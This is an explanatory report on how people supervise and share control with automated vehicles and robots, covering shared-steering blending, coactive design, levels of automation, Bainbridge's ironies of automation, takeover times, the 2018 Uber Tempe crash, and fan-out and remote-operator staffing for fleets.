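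Researchers distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the person does. Adaptive systems can change the level on a fixed schedule or in response to a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological measurement. The National Academies cite a US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A rule that required the pilot's consent would fail if she had lost consciousness.

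When there is more time, the evidence favours letting the person choose the level of automation, an approach called adaptable automation. A 2021 review cited by the National Academies found that it generally led to better performance and lower workload, and that people preferred it, but the review covered few studies. People can anticipate changes they make themselves, but they can also be too busy to make them, which is one reason some researchers recommend letting both the person and the machine make changes.

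Another way to reduce the work of adjusting a machine is to give it a "play", as a coach might give a team. The operator chooses a pattern such as "search this street", and the software fills in the details within limits she has set. Studies cited by the National Academies found that plays reduced workload, even in some conditions they were not designed for. It is less clear how well operators using plays notice that something has gone wrong.

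Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who worked on adjustable autonomy for years, came to see that the designer must work out what to adjust and when, and also predict how each change will affect everyone else's work. For example, if the robot starts to choose its own gaps in traffic, the operator may stop watching the approaching cars and be less able to help with an unusual one.

### Shared control

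When person and machine share control of the steering, the simplest method is to blend their commands:

command = *a* × human input + (1 − *a*) × machine input

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the person has full control of the steering, and at 0 the machine does. When *a* is 0.5, a driver's input of 4 degrees left and a machine's input of 2 degrees left combine to steer the vehicle 3 degrees left. Blending works well here because the two inputs are close and any angle between them is probably safe. The machine can smooth out unsteady steering while the person still guides the vehicle.

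The method fails when there are two good ways to go and a bad one between them. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left to pass it, while the machine's plan is to steer 10 degrees right. Counting left as negative and giving both equal weight, the command is

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (+10) = 0

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either input alone would have avoided it.

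Changing the weight prevents a collision only if it gives one party nearly all the control, which leaves little to share. For these two inputs the formula reduces to 10 − 20*a*. If the vehicle has to turn at least 6 degrees to get past, it clears the obstacle on the left only when *a* is at least 0.8, and on the right only when *a* is at most 0.2. Any weight between these values leads to a collision.

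The weight also doesn't specify who has the right to decide. A driver may contribute only a fifth of the steering and still be able to switch the machine off. If the software can change *a* by itself, it has authority that the formula does not show. Designers therefore have to specify who may change the weight, as well as its value.

#### Force feedback

One remedy is to let the driver feel the disagreement. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the machine's preferred angle, and the driver can yield to the force or resist it. In a simple model, her arms and the motor act like two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle. The wheel settles where the pulls balance, which is again a weighted average. The weight is now

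*a* = driver's stiffness ÷ (driver's stiffness + motor's stiffness)

so the driver can raise *a* by tightening her grip. If she and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel still points straight at the obstacle. If she holds it four times as stiffly as the motor does, *a* rises to 0.8 and the wheel turns 6 degrees left, just enough to get past.

Force feedback thus warns the driver and lets her quickly override the machine. It doesn't remove the dangerous middle position, and a driver who relaxes her hands in response to an unexpected tug may end up there. Engineers can limit the motor's force so that she can always overpower it, but a weak motor also gives less help when she makes a mistake.

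#### Inferring the driver's goal

Another remedy is for the software to estimate what the driver is trying to do and help her do it. It can start with a probability for each possible goal and revise it as she moves the wheel.

Suppose the software initially assigns a 30 per cent probability to the driver passing on the left and 70 per cent to the right. She then turns the wheel left. If drivers who intend to pass on the left make this movement 90 per cent of the time, and those who intend to pass on the right make it 10 per cent of the time, the probability that she is going left becomes

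(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

The software can now plan a path on the left as well. If both inputs are 10 degrees left, the vehicle turns 10 degrees left whatever weight each input has. The person and the software must agree on a side before their steering angles are combined.

Inferring a driver's goal from her steering takes time and can go wrong. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres while the software observes half a second of steering. The estimate may be wrong if, for example, she jerked the wheel because a wasp flew into the car. Even if the estimate is correct, her goal may be unsafe, since she may not have seen a lorry approaching on the side she is steering towards.

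A more direct approach is to let people tell the machine what they expect. In one driving-simulator prototype, the driver looks at a nearby car that seems about to cut in and presses a button or says "watch out". The software then gives more weight to slowing down or changing lanes. Because the driver contributes a prediction, the software has no conflicting steering angles to average, but the driver does have to be paying attention.

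### Coactive design

Coactive design is based on people and machines helping each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing a job into separate tasks hides the coordination the tasks require. They ask how the parties depend on each other and what each needs to know about the others.

Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the job is impossible without help, as when a robot without an arm needs somebody to open a door. Others are "soft", meaning help is not essential but would make the work faster or more reliable, as when one colleague warns another that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

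Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person relies on a guide dog to find a safe path, but the dog then needs the person to direct it where to go. A designer who adds a feature to solve one problem should therefore check what new coordination it requires.

The method has three requirements for working together:

- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of one's state and knowledge.
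- Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability means that others can influence what one does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions. An operator may direct a robot, and the robot may direct her attention to a cyclist. Increasing them does not always help, because an operator who receives every sensor reading may miss the one that matters.

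To find out what a particular system needs, the designer lists the tasks and the abilities each requires. She then assesses how well one party can perform each task and how the others could support that party. Johnson and colleagues use four colours for these assessments. For the performer, green means it can do the task, yellow means it is not fully reliable, orange means it can do the task only with help and red means it cannot do the task. The designer then repeats the assessment with the roles exchanged, since the operator could also drive with the robot's support.

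Applied to the delivery robot, part of such a table might look like this:

| Task | Robot's ability | Possible help | Who must observe, predict or direct whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button at a pedestrian crossing | None, as it has no arm | A passer-by can press it | The passer-by must notice the robot's request and expect it to wait for the green light |
| Judge whether an object in the way is passable | Not fully reliable | The operator can interpret the image | The operator must see the object, know that the robot will wait for her and be able to send an answer |
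| Choose a gap in traffic | Not fully reliable if a van blocks the view | The operator can look for hidden cars | The operator must see which cars the robot has detected and when it will start, and be able to stop it |
| Keep the wheels on course | Reliable | None, because the connection is too slow | No help to coordinate |

The second row resembles an example that Johnson and colleagues take from the roboticist Terrence Fong. When his robot was uncertain about an obstacle, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer and asked whether it could drive through. The robot acted on the person's answer, or decided for itself if no answer came in time. This simple interface met all three requirements.

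A programmer can learn much more about what to build from the table than from a level of automation. But the table takes longer to prepare, and the designer has to know what each party can do. The table won't list a passer-by's failure to understand the robot's request unless someone has thought of it.

#### The robotics contest

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and attach a hose to a tap. DARPA delayed the connection by at least half a second and limited the data that teams could send, partly to encourage them to make the robots more autonomous. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, instead accepted a penalty for using more data so that the operator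 and robot could work together. It won with 52 points, ahead of the second-placed team's 39.

For the hose task, the team first recorded a successful sequence for grasping and lifting the hose and had the robot replay it automatically. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then displayed each step in advance and let the operator pause, but she still had to abandon the sequence if something went wrong. Finally, the team let her correct, repeat or skip a step.

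During the five contest runs with the hose, the robot used 50 such sequences. Half ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the operator and robot recovered each time. The operator used a virtual arm on the screen for 99 per cent of arm commands, but occasionally had to control individual joints. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The victory is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coactive design, because the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and walking software. The recoveries are more informative, because they show how people used a specific feature when automation failed. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method.

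### Are levels of automation useful?

Supporters of coactive design have also argued for abandoning levels. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. NASA let its early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they were capable of, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. The rovers were therefore more self-sufficient than self-directed, and a single level cannot represent both qualities.

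Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage designers to treat very different kinds of work as equivalent and simultaneous activities as sequential. It isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher. Above all, a level gives little guidance about teamwork. It might specify that a robot needs approval before crossing a road, but not what the operator should see before she approves.

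They draw support from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Its task force recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels, because a mission has many functions that change over time, and each can divide the work differently. The board also wrote that people often misread Sheridan's scale to mean that a vehicle operates at a single level. This part of the criticism therefore applies more to how people used the scale than to the scale itself.

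The engineer David Kaber and Endsley defend levels on similar grounds. According to the National Academies' summary of their reply, levels define "semi-autonomous" precisely and provide a systematic way to study effects on people. They also argue that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use a numbered scale. This answers the complaint that levels are fixed, but not the one about teamwork, because a designer who has chosen a level still has to design how the person and machine interact.

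Practical experience with levels of automation is mixed. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a US aviation report on airlines that had introduced rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. Several of the airlines later dropped the definitions. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which did not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful for designing automated drilling systems, and nobody said yes.

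Levels may be more useful for explaining responsibilities to the public, but even there a simpler division might work better. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* proposes telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) has since recommended using the rival methods at different stages, with levels for the early concept of a system and coactive design for the detailed work and testing. This seems sensible for the delivery robot. A company could first use levels to compare a robot that needs approval at every road with one that crosses by itself, though this would not show which one was safe. It could then use an interdependence table to work out the cameras, messages and stop button.

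#### Do levels predict what happens when automation fails?

Levels would be more valuable if they predicted how people perform. One influential prediction is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while everything works, but make performance worse when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) report that their earlier analysis of 18 studies supported this pattern. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

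Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the result applies to difficult professional work. Only four of the 18 studies included participants who were not students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In a later experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed nuclear plant operators use an assistance system with different degrees of automation in a realistic simulator. More automation did not worsen the operators' handling of faults, and one measure suggested that it improved their awareness.

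Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a different kind of failure, in which a valve in the plant failed but the assistance system kept working and could still help the operators. The awareness measure recorded whether the operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and the number of crews may have been too small to reveal a difference in performance.

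These are strong objections to treating the experiment as a refutation, but they don't show that the effect occurs in complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). A more decisive experiment would give experienced operators an assistance system that sometimes fails, vary how much of the work it does, and measure their performance and awareness before and after the failure.

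## Can a person reliably supervise a machine that rarely needs help?

The worry that automation leaves people less able to deal with its failures is much older than the lumberjack effect. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument applies to any machine whose designers expect a person to step in when something goes wrong.

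### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Most of what remains is watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching the machine may perform like a beginner. When she does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than usual.

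The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has very little information on which to base a decision. Bainbridge also reported concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

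It is hard to keep watching a machine that rarely needs help. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

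The operator also has difficulty supervising a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than she does. She cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so she can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

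These steps don't all apply equally well to cars. A driver sees more happening through a windscreen than an operator sees on a steady dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. Loss of skill is also less of a problem for someone who still drives to work manually than for someone whose first car does most of the driving.

### More automation, worse recovery

The analysis of 18 experiments that Wickens and colleagues defended against Jamieson and Skraaning quantified part of Bainbridge's argument. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the degrees and the results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

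The average score for routine work was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall, averaging −0.29 across 11 experiments, although it rose in two of them.

The contrast was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that tested this change, the scores were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. This suggests that the failure of a program that only warns an air traffic controller about two converging aircraft is less dangerous than the failure of one that also chooses which aircraft should turn, because a controller who has been making that choice herself is still in practice.

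These scores measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much, and the −0.90 comes from at most six experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to professional work, and add that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is weaker for cars, because the students in most of the experiments are much more like ordinary drivers than like licensed plant operators.

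### How long does a driver need?

Researchers who study automated cars usually measure takeover time, which runs from when the car asks the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Their 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in that time.

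The means ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the longest coming from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
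| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second quicker |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds quicker |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer studies. A slower response also isn't always worse. Drivers who had more time took longer to respond, perhaps to look around before they acted, so a very quick takeover may only mean that the situation was urgent.

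Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), later warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* against relying on the average, because individual drivers could have taken much longer and collisions are outliers. They added that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives an example of how much drivers vary. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one in 44 of these drivers would need more than eight seconds. The real share is probably larger, because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses.

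Liang and colleagues also cite four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Manufacturers' drivers at that time were mostly trained people who expected to intervene, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a commuter who has been watching a film would take over.

According to Liang and colleagues, no fixed warning time suits every driver. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those warned very early may take the warning for a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a margin. That seems sensible for a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area, which the software can anticipate minutes ahead, but it would not help with a hazard that the software recognises one second ahead.

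The evidence on partial automation (Level 2), where the driver has to watch the road constantly, has been less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined earlier studies because their findings conflicted. Some researchers found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also saw drivers look away from the road much more often.

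### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

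The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (72 kilometres an hour). Its sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
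| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
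| 0.02 | Disengages when the employee steers | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The software's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its employees to expect them.

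Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The employee could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that time. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

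The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test with a dummy and a bicycle also found the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down significantly.

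The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That is probably enough for most people already watching the road, but it is not a generous margin.

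The investigators named the probable cause as the employee's failure to monitor the road and the software. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. Two other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later criminally charged the employee.

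#### Was it a failure of vigilance?

Bainbridge wrote about people who try to pay attention and can't. The Tempe employee chose to watch a show, so the crash is weak evidence for a half-hour limit on attention. It is much better evidence of what can happen when a company makes a person its main safeguard and seldom checks on her.

The car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. When they looked at recordings between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The problem was therefore wider than one careless operator, and Uber had reason to know about it.

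About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car to sit beside the driver and record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made this task simple enough for one person, and the change let Uber put more cars on the road. But the second employee could also watch the road, and their presence may have discouraged the driver from using a phone.

Experience with the car may have made matters worse. The employee had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. As in Bainbridge's argument, each uneventful trip gives the supervisor more reason to expect another.

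### Cameras, alerts and training

Companies can do a good deal to help the person overseeing the machine. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had brought back the second employee and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. But Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so this testing could not show how well the cameras would work at higher speeds.

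The NTSB had already called for better monitoring in privately owned cars after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. It asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to monitor more effectively whether the driver was engaged and to alert her when she wasn't. A camera can show whether her eyes are on the road, which would have been enough to catch the Tempe employee. It is less useful for detecting whether she is thinking about the traffic, because she may look without taking much in, like Bainbridge's operators with their log sheets.

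The evidence for alerts is clearer, at least for how quickly drivers take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the car added a vibration. Saving half a second is useful at motorway speed. But an alert works only if the software detects that it needs help, and in Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

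Training can preserve skills more easily than it can preserve attention. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. Some operators evidently wanted the practice, because at one plant she knew, they switched to manual control at night unless the managers were there. She advised against introducing artificial computer failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

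The one-second improvement Zhang and colleagues found between first and second takeovers also suggests that practice helps, although it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The Tempe employee had completed Uber's three-week course, which included exercises with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. She may well have known how to avoid the woman, but she wasn't looking.

### What drivers say about control

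Survey research is more reassuring. The sociologist Johannes Weyer and his colleagues surveyed drivers of cars with assistance systems, and the drivers did not report the loss of control that critics of automation had expected.

People are the best source on whether a system confuses them, whether it relieves them and whether they still feel in charge. Bainbridge cited a preliminary study in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or automatic. If drivers of assisted cars felt helpless, that would be a serious objection to the cars, even if nobody crashed.

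Drivers cannot easily judge how they would cope with a failure they have never experienced. A driver whose lane-centring system has worked for two years may feel in control because she has never had to handle a failure. Complacent drivers and justifiably confident ones could therefore give the same answer in a questionnaire.

People can also misreport what they did. The Tempe employee told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her phone was in her purse. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and the streaming company's records showed that her show was playing. An anonymous survey participant lacks her obvious reason to protect herself, but most drivers would struggle to recall how often they had glanced away in the last three minutes.

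Weyer's results therefore count against the claim that assistance makes drivers feel powerless, but they are little evidence against Bainbridge's claim about performance. A researcher could test both claims by asking drivers how much control they feel they have, then recording how the same people respond when the system unexpectedly needs help.

### Why some carmakers skip Level 3

At Level 3 (conditional automation), drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. They no longer have to keep constant watch, which Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. But the other problem she raised remains, because drivers must understand the traffic and recover their skills within seconds, perhaps after half an hour of reading.

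A manufacturer of a Level 3 car must therefore build software that can drive unsupervised until the driver responds, and plan for a driver who responds badly. If a company can do this, it may prefer to continue to Level 4, where the car brings itself to a safe stop. Otherwise it may prefer Level 2, where the driver watches throughout and can correct mistakes the software has not yet detected.

Bainbridge favoured automatic stopping where it was simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

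The commercial case for Level 3 is that drivers can do other things while the car drives. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who expects people to pay more readily for a system once they no longer have to watch the road. Drivers using a hands-free Level 2 system still have to watch it, so they can't answer email.

General Motors plans to introduce such an "eyes-off" system in 2028, and Abuelsamid says a group of companies is aiming for the same year. GM has been recording volunteers' eye movements, sweating and heart responses in a simulator. The system will start on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and then spread to large petrol SUVs, pickups and crossovers. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM gave no date for that wider release.

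Volkswagen is starting its Level 3 rollout in China. In July, Carscoops reported on the two models Volkswagen had chosen (*Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, 2026). In October, the company received a permit to test Level 3 driving in Hefei, and it hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026).

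Other German manufacturers have been expanding Level 2. Audi gave its largest SUV hands-free Level 2 driving years after abandoning Level 3, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026). Mercedes and BMW have sold Level 3 systems in Germany, but the products they announced in November 2026 were Level 2. Chilton (2026) reported in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* that BMW's system will assist drivers on city streets and country roads in Germany from 2027.

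Mercedes will bring hands-free motorway driving to the United States in spring 2027, at up to 85 miles an hour on approved roads. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a second Mercedes system that can drive through a city from start to destination, as long as the driver keeps her hands on the wheel and supervises it. This system does nearly all the driving but still depends on a person to notice its mistakes. As the software improves and mistakes become rarer, the driver is likely to find them harder to catch.

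## How many robots can one person direct?

A driver who supervises an automated car watches one machine, but a company with a fleet of delivery robots would like one employee to look after many, since each robot needs help only now and then. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can direct without any standing idle.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again.

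Suppose a delivery robot works well for 9 minutes and then needs an operator for 1 minute. In each 10-minute cycle it takes up a tenth of her time. She can give the other 9 minutes to nine more robots, so she can direct 10 in all. In general,

robots per person = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

which is the same as

robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With these figures, the formula gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. If each robot needs 2.5 minutes of help, perhaps because the operator has a poor map, the answer falls to 9 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 4.6. She can keep four robots going, and a fifth would spend part of its time waiting. An ordinary car has a neglect time of almost zero, so the formula gives one car per driver.

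The "+ 1" is the robot she is helping. If robots stand still while they get help, only nine of the ten are working at any time.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slow robot for longer, but the robot also takes longer to arrive. A robot that needs elaborate instructions may run for hours and still take more of the operator's time than a simpler one.

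In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, because earlier participants had often collected their payment without trying hard. Each person had 18 robots to find 10 targets.

| What the robot did at an obstacle | Average number active, many obstacles | Average number active, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 |
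| Bounced off and tried to continue | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planned a way around what it could detect nearby | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Interaction time consists mostly of thinking, which nobody can time directly, so Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from the other figures. Because all the robots had the same controls, the result should have been about the same for each type if the formula was right. It was in these two races, but not when a smaller screen forced people to scroll. The robots that stopped at obstacles then took more effort than the other two types. Olsen and Wood noticed that people could barely keep one of these robots moving, and spent their time entering commands rather than planning.

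In another race, Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots slower so that people could keep more of them active. As the average number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the calculated effort per interaction rose by nearly 40 per cent. Each robot therefore needs more attention when there are more of them, whereas the formula treats interaction time as fixed. The real limit is probably lower than the formula predicts, especially since these simulated robots never crashed.

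### New situations and queues

Some of the extra effort comes from choosing which robot to help. Software can choose for the operator, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a wind storm he would mostly see swaying trees.

The operator then has to understand the robot's situation, plan what it should do and express the plan as a command. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the need to understand the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. The operator sees what is in front of the robot's camera, but has to remember or find out what is beside and behind it. If the robots differ, she also has to recall what this robot can do.

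Robots may also have to queue for help. One operator has just enough time for the 10 robots in the example, but only if they ask for help in turn. If they ask at random moments, and the 9 minutes of working alone and 1 minute of help are only averages, the standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer gives an average of 7.5 working robots. Each robot waits about two minutes, on average, before the operator starts helping it. The operator is still idle 17 per cent of the time, when no robot needs help.

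### When every robot asks at once

Assuming that requests come at random is still fairly optimistic, because robots of the same design in the same town often have trouble for the same reason.

If three assistants support 60 delivery robots, and each robot needs one minute of help once an hour, the robots create 60 minutes of work every hour. The assistants have 180 minutes between them, so they are busy a third of the time. If the requests arrive evenly, no robot waits.

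If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 60 robots need help at the same moment, the assistants take 20 minutes to clear the queue, and the average robot waits nine and a half minutes. The assistants are still busy for only a third of the hour, so the hourly average is the same in both cases and doesn't show the longer waits.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, calculates that if software did all the driving in the United States and needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support it. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if all of those needed an operator at once, the whole country would not have nearly enough.

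A smaller version of this problem occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Requests spiked, and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

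Stalled vehicles can also block each other, as some of the taxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Somebody may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Adding staff is only a partial answer, since most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Sharing staff between areas is cheaper. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) simulated a day of traffic at 1,097 freeway merges in southern California. A remote supervisor watched a merging car only when a collision was possible. This needed over 99 per cent fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car.

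Their formula also shows why sharing supervisors helps. Suppose two areas have five supervisors each, and each area has enough work to keep two of them busy on average. About 3.7 per cent of requests would arrive when all five were busy. If the areas pool their ten supervisors, this falls to 0.5 per cent, because one area is often quiet while the other is busy. A storm that hit both areas would remove much of that advantage. The formula assumes that requests are independent, and Hickert and colleagues simulated an ordinary Wednesday, so their result is good evidence about normal days but provides very little evidence about blackouts.

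*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) drops that assumption and calculates how many remote operators a taxi fleet would need when requests arrive in groups. A company can use such a model only if it can guess how large the groups will be. The company can also try to make the groups smaller. Waymo, for example, gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

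### How robots divide work among themselves

Robots that help each other need less help from a person. In the simulation by Hickert and colleagues, cars that changed lanes to make room for a merging car improved the system's reliability by a factor of several thousand on average. Cooperating robots can also divide tasks among themselves.

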